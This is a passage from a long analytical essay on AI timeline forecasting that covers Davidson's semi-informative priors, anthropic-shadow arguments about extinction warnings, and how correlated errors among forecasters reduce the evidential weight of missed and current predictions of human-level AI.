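Both mistakes are easy to make about AI dates. One is to keep the total probability of human-level AI fixed after decades of missed dates. That is correct only for someone who was completely certain at the start, like Sherlock Holmes in the story where he never doubts that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and finds it in the last one. The other is to let the total fall but never raise the chance for the next period, which is a mistake if the event has a limited number of periods left in which it could happen.

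### A constant chance that nobody knows

That last condition may not hold for AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) modeled the case where it doesn't. He was forecasting when computer programs will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year since 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. In this model, a year without success uses up nothing and is only slight evidence that the yearly chance is low.

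If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* sets how strongly the first estimate resists new evidence. Davidson preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. With his central first-year chance of 1/300 and *v* set to 1, the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 bring the chance down to 1/364.

This is a fall of less than a fifth. It is small because the chance of arrival within those 64 years was only 18% under the model, so it is no surprise that the event didn't happen. The chance of arrival between 2021 and 2036 is about 4%, compared with 5% for a 16-year period at the beginning.

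A more optimistic starting estimate would have fallen much further. A first-year chance of 1/100 falls to 1/164 after the same 64 failures. The rule that the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace proposed for cases of complete ignorance starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/66, a thirty-third of its original value. Davidson rejected Laplace's starting point because it would have meant a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research. He concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against arrival by 2036. Within his framework, anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must have expected from the outset that the work would take hundreds or thousands of years.

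The result therefore depends on the first-year chance, and the evidence for it is thin. One of Davidson's comparisons used 11 ambitious scientific and technological goals, which took a median of 75 years to achieve. He called all his arguments for the range from 1/1000 to 1/100 fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model, thought the idea useless because AI research had no clear-cut first attempt and the chance of success in one attempt would be unrelated to the chance in later ones. Davidson had already addressed part of this complaint, arguing that the model need not be literally true as long as it gives a reasonable spread of probability over arrival dates.

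### What decides between rising and falling

Each empty drawer in the search for the letter raises the chance for the next drawer, because it rules out a place where the letter could have been. In Davidson's model, an empty year rules out nothing and is slight evidence that success is hard, so the chance for the next year falls. Which pattern fits a real event depends on whether the forecaster knows of an end-point, a time by which the event will probably have happened. Davidson's framework cannot represent such knowledge, which he lists among its weaknesses.

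Even if an event is almost certain to happen eventually, its chance of happening in the next year may barely rise as years pass without it. Suppose someone in 1956 was 99% sure that human-level AI would arrive by 2500, with every year equally likely. By the end of 2025, 69 years without it would have raised her estimate for the next year from 0.18% to 0.21%, an increase too small to matter. Alexander's remark about the year 2500 therefore supports a high probability that human-level AI will arrive eventually, but does little to show that the risk is greater this year than last.

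The chance can also rise without a near end-point if some measurable quantity brings the event closer. A ruler's death becomes more likely with age, and mortality tables show by how much. A drug's effect becomes more likely with a higher dose. For AI, the obvious quantity is computing power, though nobody has a table showing how much more likely human-level AI becomes with each increase. In Davidson's report, the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15% when he counted percentage increases in the computing power used to develop the largest systems as attempts, instead of calendar years. Each failure still lowered the estimated chance that the next attempt would succeed, but growth in computing power was expected to produce far more attempts per year.

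He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of the event in the next year starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of the constant-chance model's, because they contain no information about how many steps remain. A forecaster who predicts a steep rise needs evidence about the remaining steps, which a list of past dates doesn't provide.

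Taking one step safely can even make the next one safer. One reply to Alexander's post argued that Russia had complained loudly so many times that its threats had lost their force, so delivering a powerful missile was safer late in the war than it would have been at the start. If that is right, the drug is a poor comparison for those deliveries, because surviving 500 mg does not make 1,000 mg less poisonous.

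### Counting the same empty years twice

In all these models, the probability of the event already reflects the time that has passed without it, so a list of missed forecasts mostly repeats the same information. Anyone who knew that no human-level AI existed at the end of 1980 could have worked out from the dates alone that Good's forecast for 1978 and Simon's for 1980 had failed.

Suppose a hearer considers two views of an event equally likely. On the first view, the event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and on the second, a 0.2% chance. Ten forecasters say that it will happen within 30 years, but the hearer knows nothing about them and gives their forecasts no weight. Thirty years pass without the event. The probability of this outcome was 55% on the first view and 94% on the second, so her credence in the first view should fall from 50% to 37%.

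She then remembers the ten forecasts. Given that the event did not happen, all ten were bound to fail on either view, so her credence should stay at 37%. If she treated each forecast as separate evidence and applied the same correction ten times, she would be counting the same 30 years ten times and would end up at 0.4%.

The failed predictions lower her trust in the forecasters, and if she had raised her credence in the event because of what they said, she should reverse that increase. But she should not lower the base rate twice, once because the event did not happen in those years and again because people had predicted that it would.

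Even if forecasters are more likely to predict early dates when the event is far off, those predictions were evidence that it was far off as soon as they were published, and their later failure adds no further evidence.

For simplicity, the two-type model in the previous section kept the base rate at 10% through every failure. If the base rate instead fell in the proportion that Davidson's central figures give, it would drop to a little over 8%. A hearer who completely distrusted the source would then assign the event that probability after the next forecast, and further failures could lower it only by adding more years in which the event did not happen.

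### Warnings that nobody could survive to confirm

If human-level AI arrives and people look back on the predicted dates, they will find some that were right. But if a warning of certain human extinction comes true, no one will be left to record it, so anyone who ever examines the record of such warnings will find only false alarms.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that history is a misleading guide to risks that could have wiped out humanity, because only survivors can look back on it. In its simplest example, a huge volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Only about 9% of the histories in which people survive include an eruption, so survivors who judged the danger by how often it appears in their past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit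 as the chance of survival approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the paper recommends placing no confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already made a similar point about the destruction of the Earth. Observers can only live in places that have escaped destruction, so they cannot infer from their planet's long survival that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the ages of planets and the relatively late formation of the Earth to estimate, with 99.9% confidence, that outside causes produce such disasters less than once per billion years.

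If this reasoning is right, survivors can learn nothing about the danger from the failure of past extinction warnings. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. He agrees that, if we take survival for granted, the true rate of potentially fatal disasters is probably higher than the rate in the historical record. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low. He argues that the two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a true rate close to the observed one.

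The volcano example can show the cancellation. Suppose nobody knows whether the chance of an eruption during the period was 50% or 5%, and the chance of surviving an eruption is again one in ten.

| | If the chance was 50% | If the chance was 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People survive the period | 55% | 95.5% |
| Survivors find no eruption in their past | 90.9% | 99.5% |
| Both | 50% | 95% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, and it equals the probability that no eruption happened. People who are alive and have no eruption in their past should therefore multiply the odds that the lower chance of an eruption is the right one by 95/50, or 1.9. They would use the same factor for an eruption that could not have hurt anyone. If the eruption were certain to kill everyone, no survivor in either column would have an eruption in their past, but the chances of surviving would be 50% and 95%,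 so the factor would still be 1.9.

The disagreement is over whether people may use their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas says they may, because on standard accounts of evidence a person should go by what she has observed, and it doesn't matter in itself that she could hardly have observed anything different. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the point with a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. Observers under a blue sky tend to have had fewer catastrophes than average, but if they already know their planet's history, the colour gives them no further information about the risk. Thomas's position seems stronger, since on the opposing view survivors could learn nothing from coming through a danger, however many times they did so.

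Extinction warnings then lose credibility at the same rate as other warnings. Suppose someone warns before each of ten experiments that it has a 1% chance of ending the world, a rival says there is no chance, and a listener initially gives both views equal credence. After ten safe experiments, her credence in the 1% estimate should be 47.5%. If the estimate had been 50%, her credence in it should be 0.1%. Both figures would be the same for warnings of a power cut. But a forecaster of power cuts can regain lost trust with one correct warning, while a forecaster of extinction can regain it only by correctly predicting smaller events that people will survive.

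## How many independent failures the record contains

Missed dates lower trust in the forecasters. In the two-type model above, five failures in a row cut the hearer's trust from 80% to 6%, and sixty-five would leave almost none.

That calculation treats every failure as a separate test. Suppose instead that one person worked out a date and 64 others copied it. If the date passes without the predicted event, all 65 forecasts fail because of the same mistake. Real forecasters fall somewhere between full independence and copying.

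### The effective number of forecasters

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources. If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*, the effective number is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

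The effective number is *k* when the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and falls to 1 when everyone makes the same error (*r* = 1).

To see where the formula comes from, split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part. If the errors have variance σ² (their average squared size, when they average out to zero), the shared part contributes *r*σ² and the private part (1 − *r*)σ². Averaging the forecasts makes the private errors partly cancel but leaves the shared error untouched:

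variance of the average = *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ² ÷ *k*

The average of *n* independent forecasts has variance σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance of the average of the correlated forecasts and solving for *n* gives the effective number of independent forecasts. Adding forecasters doesn't remove the error they share, so the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

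| Forecasters | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 65 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

If each forecast of a date is typically off by 20 years, the average of 65 independent forecasts would typically be off by about two and a half years. If the forecasters' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by about 11 years, roughly the same as the average of three independent forecasts. The first ten forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and the other 55 together would add only about 0.5. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically why an extra correlated expert usually adds so little.

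Clemen and Winkler's result concerns the precision of numerical estimates, such as a predicted year. A missed date is a yes-or-no outcome, so using the formula to count failures is an approximation. Suppose all 65 dates had passed and the hearer began 80% sure that forecasters in this field are informative. Her trust would fall to 0.3% if the correlation *r* were 0.1, to 23% if it were 0.3, and to 45% if it were 0.5. The discount therefore depends much more on *r* than on the length of the list.

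Nobody can work out *r* from the AI record. Measuring how strongly two people's errors are correlated requires their responses to many questions with known answers, but all the forecasts of human-level AI concern one event that has not happened. Any value for *r* has to come from other fields, or from an account of why forecasters make the same errors.

### Why forecasters make the same errors

The simplest reason forecasters' errors are correlated is that they have seen the same evidence. Suppose two people each estimate how long a technology will take by averaging ten past projects, and six of the projects are the same. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and the average of their estimates is only as accurate as an average of 12.5 independent projects, instead of 20. Even if hundreds more people each averaged those six projects with four of their own, the average of all the estimates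 would be only as accurate as an average of fewer than 17 independent projects, because the same six would make up 60% of every estimate.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu draw on earlier writers for a longer list of reasons why experts agree. Experts in a field mostly share the same basic information, have similar training and use similar methods. They also read each other's published opinions and discuss them openly, which makes their judgements even more alike.

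In their own model, experts don't discuss their opinions, and each opinion is a weighted average of cues plus random noise. A cue is any piece of evidence, such as a medical test or a share price. If two experts use the same cues with the same weights, their opinions differ only because of noise. When the variance of the noise is one ninth that of the noise-free judgement, their opinions have a correlation of 0.9. If each expert instead relies on a single cue that the other ignores, their opinions are still correlated if the cues are. With the same amount of noise, two cues with a correlation of 0.5 produce opinions with a correlation of 0.45.

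Broomell and Budescu found that agreement between experts usually depends more on the correlation between the cues than on the weights the experts choose, especially when there are many cues. They also concluded that completely uncorrelated experts must be very rare, so anyone who counts 65 forecasts as 65 independent tests is assuming something that hardly ever happens.

The researchers tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who valued players from four or five statistics without seeing the players' names. When the average correlation between the statistics was 0.74, the average correlation between the experts' valuations was 0.88. When the statistics had a correlation of 0.27, the valuations had a correlation of 0.61. The model's predictions were within about 0.08 of the observed values in all four groups. The test was small. Because the researchers gave everyone in a group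 the same statistics, it shows the effect of shared evidence but not how much evidence experts usually share.

Earlier studies that Broomell and Budescu cite found correlations between experts' judgements of 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting page sales at *Time* magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures don't measure how closely the experts' errors were correlated. Two excellent weather forecasters will agree nearly every day because both are following the weather, but their small errors may be unrelated.

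Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured something closer to the *r* in the formula. He used data from 40 panels, in which 698 experts had given ranges for quantities whose true values later became known, and recorded where the true value fell in each expert's range. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that correlation, 65 forecasters are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 2.6. Cooke's panels answered technical questions in their own fields. Experts may be more or less likely to make the same errors on those questions than on the arrival of a new technology, but 0.39 is a better starting point than zero.

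### The groups behind the 65 forecasts

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in his collection by who had made them.

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A connected group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Others | 29 |

These numbers add up to 75, but the 29 is probably a slip for 19, which would make the total 65. The 46 forecasts in the three named groups are 71% of 65, which fits Muehlhauser's figure of about 70%, but only 61% of 75. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 3.2 for either total. The collection includes forecasts whether or not their dates have passed, so 65 is an upper limit on the failures in it.

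Each named group had its own reasons to be wrong together. Early AI scientists commonly believed that chess contained the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered chess would reveal principles that worked everywhere. Some also expected to find out how people think within a few years. Anyone who held these beliefs would have named an early date, and when the beliefs turned out to be wrong, all the dates based on them failed together. The scientists also knew each other's opinions. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

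The futurists of the 1990s met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed future technology and the prospect of self-improving machines. Those who weren't on the lists spoke or wrote regularly to several people who were.

Kruel's interviewees had less in common. They included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier, and Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind. But Kruel asked them more or less the same questions within about two years, and Muehlhauser was tempted to treat all the interviews as one survey.

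Two of the three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992 came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the third came from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power to the point where a machine would match an estimate of the human brain's computing power. If that method is unsound, the three forecasts count as a single independent failure.

If errors within each named group have a correlation of 0.5, the early scientists count as 1.7 independent forecasters, the futurists as 1.9 and the interviewees as 1.9. If errors were unrelated between groups, the three groups' 46 forecasts would count as about five and a half independent ones. Nineteen other forecasts, loosely connected with a correlation of 0.1, would add nearly seven, for a total of about 12.

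That total is probably too high, because the groups were connected. Nilsson belonged to the early generation and also gave Kruel an interview. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, had co-founded. Everyone was also forecasting the same event, so an unforeseen difficulty would have made most of the dates too early at once. If every pair of forecasts had a correlation of at least 0.1, any average of them would be worth at most ten independent forecasts. A count of about three to ten independent failures is defensible, but it rests on assumed correlations.

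The way the forecasts were collected also made them more alike. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection, mostly from forecasts that were easy for them to find. Muehlhauser suspects that people in other circles, such as machine learning, might have found a fairly different set, and he came across several suitable forecasts that the collection had missed. He also thinks most early AI scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. Their forecasts would have made the record more varied and probably less embarrassing.

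### Attempts to measure correlation and correct for it

When researchers have many questions with known answers, they can estimate the correlation between forecasters and allow for it. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) used the probabilities that 85 people gave to 180 statements. It assumed that each probability depends on the person's skill and the statement's difficulty, so people err together because they all face the same hard statements.

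The statements included some that nearly everyone knew, such as that London is the capital of England. Others misled most people, who were confident, for instance, that English was the official language of the United States, which was false when they answered. The average correlation between two people's answers was about 0.3 for true statements and for false ones. Methods that assumed independence produced combined answers that were far too certain. The best of them had a Brier score of 0.141, compared with 0.118 for the new model (lower is better). A method that corrected each person's answers and then averaged them scored 0.125, so most of the improvement did not require modelling correlation.

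The misleading statement is a useful comparison for predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. If 80 people give the same wrong answer to one trick question, an examiner learns something about the question but little about how those people would do on the next one. The arrival date of human-level AI may have been such a question in 1960. The new model can't show whether it was, because it must be fitted to questions with known answers and can't represent subgroups with their own correlations, which make up Muehlhauser's collection.

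Other results are less favourable to modelling dependence. Save (2025) tested several methods on 47 studies in which experts had judged quantities that later became known, in *Decoupled Copula Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The methods used copulas, functions that describe how several quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. Save fitted each copula to all but one of a study's questions and checked how well it described the experts' errors on the question left out. One common type did better than assuming independence in 44% of the tests and worse in 56%. The most cautious version, which ignored all but the strongest links between experts, did better in 39% and worse in 24%, with no difference in the rest. Save concluded that modelling dependence had limited benefits, and that the improvements came from correcting experts' biases, such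 as always guessing too low or giving ranges that are too narrow.

Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, had reached a different conclusion. They measured the correlation in 45 studies, compared methods on them, and found that Bayesian methods that include correlation generally did better than methods that leave it out. But those methods can differ in other ways too. Save's test better isolates the effect of including correlation because it changed only the dependence part of a single model.

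But Save's result does not show that experts' errors are nearly independent. Such studies often have fewer than 15 questions with known answers, too few to reliably estimate the correlations among a dozen experts' errors. Save attributes the poor results of the more flexible copulas to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the sample. Using an imprecise estimate of correlation can give worse results than ignoring correlation, even when the true correlation is large. Cooke could reject independence for most of his experts.

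The finding about bias may matter more for AI dates than the one about dependence. A constant bias towards early dates is a reason to move the next forecast later, but a single shared mistake is not. Forecasts of one event can't distinguish the two, however many forecasters missed it, because both make everyone's date too early.

The formula also assumes that private errors cancel out as the group grows. Cooke found that the percentage errors in his panels included values so extreme that their running average never settled, and larger panels tended to have slightly larger average errors. Dates are less prone to such extreme errors than the quantities his panels estimated, one of which a panel missed by eight orders of magnitude. But forecasts of human-level AI have ranged from a few years to centuries, and some people answer "never", which can't be averaged. For dates like these, even the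 effective number may overstate how much a large group knows.

### Agreement among today's forecasters

A defender of current AI forecasts can use the formula to count 65 failures as only a handful of independent ones, but the formula also reduces the weight of agreement among current forecasters. Suppose ten of them predict human-level AI by a certain year, each forecast has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the base rate is 10%. If the forecasts were independent, the hearer's credence should rise to 99.98%. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten count as about 2.7 independent forecasters, and her credence should rise to about 68%, compared with 25% after a single forecast.

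The ceiling applies to large surveys too. At a correlation of 0.3, 2,000 respondents provide as much information as 3.3 independent forecasters, and the first ten alone provide as much as 2.7. A survey that size measures precisely what the field thinks, but it does not give a precise date. Cooke found that agreement among the experts on a panel did not predict how well the panel performed.

Critics and defenders can both be tempted to correct for correlation on only one side. A critic who counts 65 missed dates as 65 failures but calls today's agreement herd behaviour assumes a correlation near 0 among the old forecasts and near 1 among the current ones. A defender who blames the old failures on one small circle but cites the number of people who now expect human-level AI soon makes the opposite assumptions. The two correlations may differ, but group size is not evidence that they do. Anyone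 who claims a difference needs evidence about what each group read, which methods it used and how closely its members followed each other.

Adding forecasters who bring different evidence raises the effective number much faster than adding more from the same circle. Ten forecasters from one circle with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, while five from each of two unrelated circles are worth 3.3. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Robin Hogarth, who showed that an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can be a better addition than one with a stronger individual record. A predicted date therefore deserves more weight when unrelated circles agree on it than when it comes from one circle, and if it passes without the event, the failure also counts more.

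## When one group's failures count against another group's forecast

Most people who forecast human-level AI today did not make the earlier forecasts whose dates have passed. Simon, Good and Minsky, who made some of those forecasts, are dead, and their successors have different evidence and often different methods. A critic who counts the earlier failures against today's forecasters assumes that both groups err for some of the same reasons.

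To work out how much the old record should count, we can divide forecasters into cohorts, groups that share a period, a method or a social circle. Each forecaster's error has three parts. The common part is the same in every cohort, perhaps because people always expect their own field to advance faster than it does. The cohort part is the same for everyone in a cohort but differs between cohorts. One source of such error was the early AI scientists' belief that chess contained the essence of thought. The individual part is specific to one forecaster. The variances of these parts are *C*, *G* and *I*, respectively.

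### The transfer weight

Suppose *m* cohorts of *n* forecasters each have a record. Averaging again reduces only the errors that not everyone shares, *G* across the *m* cohorts and *I* across all *mn* people:

variance of the average error = *C* + *G*/*m* + *I*/(*mn*)

A forecaster from a new cohort shares only the common part with them. The covariance between her error and the old average, which measures how far the two vary together, is therefore *C*. The best linear estimate of her error is the old average multiplied by this covariance and divided by the variance of the old average. The multiplier is the transfer weight, the fraction of the old cohorts' average error that a hearer should expect of the new one:

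transfer weight = *C* ÷ (*C* + *G*/*m* + *I*/(*mn*))

The formula assumes that the three parts are unrelated and that a hearer who has seen no record has no reason to expect forecasts to be too early rather than too late. The table shows the weights when *C* = 1, *G* = 2 and *I* = 3.

| Cohorts with a record | 1 forecaster in each | 5 in each | 50 in each | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
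| 3 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If the record consists of five failures from one cohort, a hearer should expect a newcomer's error to be 28% of the cohort's average error. Another 45 failures from the same cohort would raise this share only to 33%, and it can never exceed one third however many more are added. Adding two more cohorts of five to the original five failures would raise it to 54%. Ten failures from ten separate cohorts count twice as much against a newcomer as fifty from a single cohort.

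These figures assume that the newcomer is from outside the cohorts with a record. A sixth member of the original cohort would also share the part of the error common to that cohort, so a hearer should expect her error to be 83% of the five forecasters' average. The same record can therefore count almost decisively against a disciple of the old forecasters but only weakly against an outsider.

The transfer weight is the fraction of the old error to correct for in the new forecast, not the probability that the new forecast is wrong. Even with three cohorts of five on record, the correction reduces the variance of the newcomer's error by only 9%, from 6 to about 5.5, because most of her error comes from her own cohort and herself, and the old record contains no information about either.

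### How large the old errors were

The weight multiplies a cohort's average error, but if the predicted event still hasn't happened, we know only the minimum that error could be. Suppose five people in one cohort predicted in 1966 that an event would happen within 20 years, and it has not happened by 2026. Each was wrong by at least 40 years. With a weight of 0.28, a hearer should move a newcomer's date at least 11 years later, so a forecast of ten years becomes at least 21.

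Measuring errors in years may be a mistake, because people who forecast a short wait usually err by fewer years. The five forecasts predicted a wait of 20 years, and it has already lasted 60, so they were too short by a factor of at least three. Applying the same weight to the logarithm of that factor multiplies the newcomer's ten years by about 1.36, to nearly 14 years. The two corrections differ by seven years, although they use the same record and the same weight. Proportions seem the better choice when the old and new forecasts cover periods of different lengths.

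Both corrections will grow if the event continues not to happen. But they are too large if the critic has averaged only the forecasts that have already failed and left out the same cohorts' forecasts for dates still to come.

### What the spread of forecasts already reveals

When people forecast the same event, their errors differ by exactly as much as their forecasts do. If one group says 2033 and another says 2051, their errors will be 18 years apart whenever the event happens. The cohort and individual parts of the error are therefore already visible in the disagreement between forecasters. The common part moves everyone's date by the same amount, so nobody can measure it before the event.

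Forecasts of human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), differ widely between groups. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, from the research project AI Impacts, sorts published predictions made since 2000 according to the forecaster's occupation. The median predicted date was 2033 for researchers who work specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. These medians come from only about 40 statements made over at least 12 years, and occupation is a rough substitute for cohort. Even so, the medians are too far apart for all the groups to have made nearly the same error.

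The transfer weight then depends on the size of the common part, *C*. With *G* and *I* as before and one cohort of five on record, the weight is 0.09 if *C* is a quarter and 0.61 if *C* is 4. We can't estimate *C* from the AI record, so the argument has to be about why forecasters go wrong.

### Reasons to expect the same error from everyone

One possible cause of failed forecasts is selection bias, which affects every generation of AI researchers. People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, so the field will contain too many optimists even if each of them reasons honestly. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, compared groups and put the bias at no more than about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, with several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders. But it could not rule out that some of the gap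 exists because the people closest to the work know more. The bias affects only forecasts that depend on personal judgement.

Publishing adds to the effect. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a stronger reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer the more alarming book. People who compile predictions can make this worse. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from AI Impacts, describes a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test (pass for a person in conversation) by 2029. A database recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and left out Kapor's "no". In what AI Impacts calls a very rough comparison, surveys, which also include people with unexciting views, give median dates less than a decade later than public statements do.

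A third suspicion is that forecasters choose a comfortable distance rather than estimating a date. Alexander recounts Platt's Law in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest listeners and late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired by then. If this habit is common, forecasts from every decade will share the same error.

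The best-known evidence for a shared error comes from a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, assembled. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 predictions that implied a date for human-level AI, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and a graph of how many years away those 15 had put human-level AI showed an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent predictions could well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

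They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it, so this probably isn't the error the forecasters have in common.

### Two faults in the database argument

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert intuition, rather than the forecaster's profession. Good, Kurzweil, Brooks, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared on both sides of the comparison between experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake and attributed it to a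 misunderstanding between the two authors about what the data meant.

Armstrong then recalculated the results by occupation, and the groups no longer looked alike. The share of predictions that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else, although he called the data "incredibly sparse".

Grace's correction does not affect the comparison with failed predictions, because a prediction fails when its date passes, whoever made it. That comparison has a separate fault, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an imaginary case. In a simplified version, three people predict how far away an event is, first in 1980, then in 1990 and again in 2000. Each time, one says 10 years, one says 20 and one says 30. By the end of 2010, all three of the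 10-year forecasts, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones have failed. The average for these six failed forecasts is 17 years, compared with 20 years for all nine.

The forecasters' habits never changed in this example, but the failed forecasts cover shorter periods on average than the whole set because short forecasts fail sooner. If the failed forecasts instead resemble the whole set, recent forecasters must be choosing shorter periods than earlier ones did. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala noticed is therefore evidence that newer forecasts differ from older ones.

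Comparing old and new forecasts directly avoids counting one group's failures against another. AI Impacts found that people writing before and after 2000 predicted similar numbers of years until human-level AI, and that any differences could easily be due to chance. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen less than 2% of the time if old and new forecasters had the same habits. But the computer scientists in Michie's survey gave a median of about 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys.

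The similarity after 1980 is weak evidence of a shared habit. Forecasters who used new information should have changed their answers as it came in, but even a good forecaster may keep predicting a similar wait. In Davidson's constant-chance model, for example, a year without success leaves the expected wait almost unchanged.

### Reasons to expect different errors

Later forecasters know what earlier ones got wrong. They dropped the early belief about chess, for instance, after Deep Blue. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because many had learned from the failure of earlier optimism. A group that corrects for its predecessors' mistakes will make smaller errors than they did, and may even overcorrect.

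Forecasting methods have also changed, which matters if some are better than others. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which came after the database study, examined five well-known cases and concluded that models did better than expert judgement. Five famous cases are a poor sample, since predictions often become famous for being bold. A model can also contain the same error as the intuition it replaces. Moravec and Waltz used calculations, but their dates depended on the assumption that enough computing power would produce AI.

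Definitions can separate forecasts as much as methods do. Surveys of AI researchers include one question about when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another about when machines will be able to do so for every occupation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, compares the median answers.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
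|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

If the people surveyed put the two events 70 years apart, a date that fails under the first definition is weak evidence about a date under the second. Critics can also point to an inconsistency in the table. An occupation is a kind of task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the dates in the right-hand column should be no later than those in the left. The inconsistency suggests that many respondents had no settled view, which might be true of any group of busy researchers.

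Surveys from 2016 and 2022 gave partial support to the idea that researchers habitually predict milestones a fixed number of years away. Alexander compared the predicted dates for 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and found that the median one had moved three years later, half the shift that a fixed distance would produce over six years. But when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task came 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The predicted wait had shrunk from 38 years to 24, which would not have happened if respondents were just repeating a customary number.

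### Tests that could separate the explanations

Short-term forecasts can be scored, and scoring them shows whether different cohorts miss in the same direction. By the time Alexander graded the 2022 survey, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than the median respondent expected. Some had already been reached when the survey went out.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same kind of error in a 2022 tournament that asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions settled by mid-2025. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it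 most.

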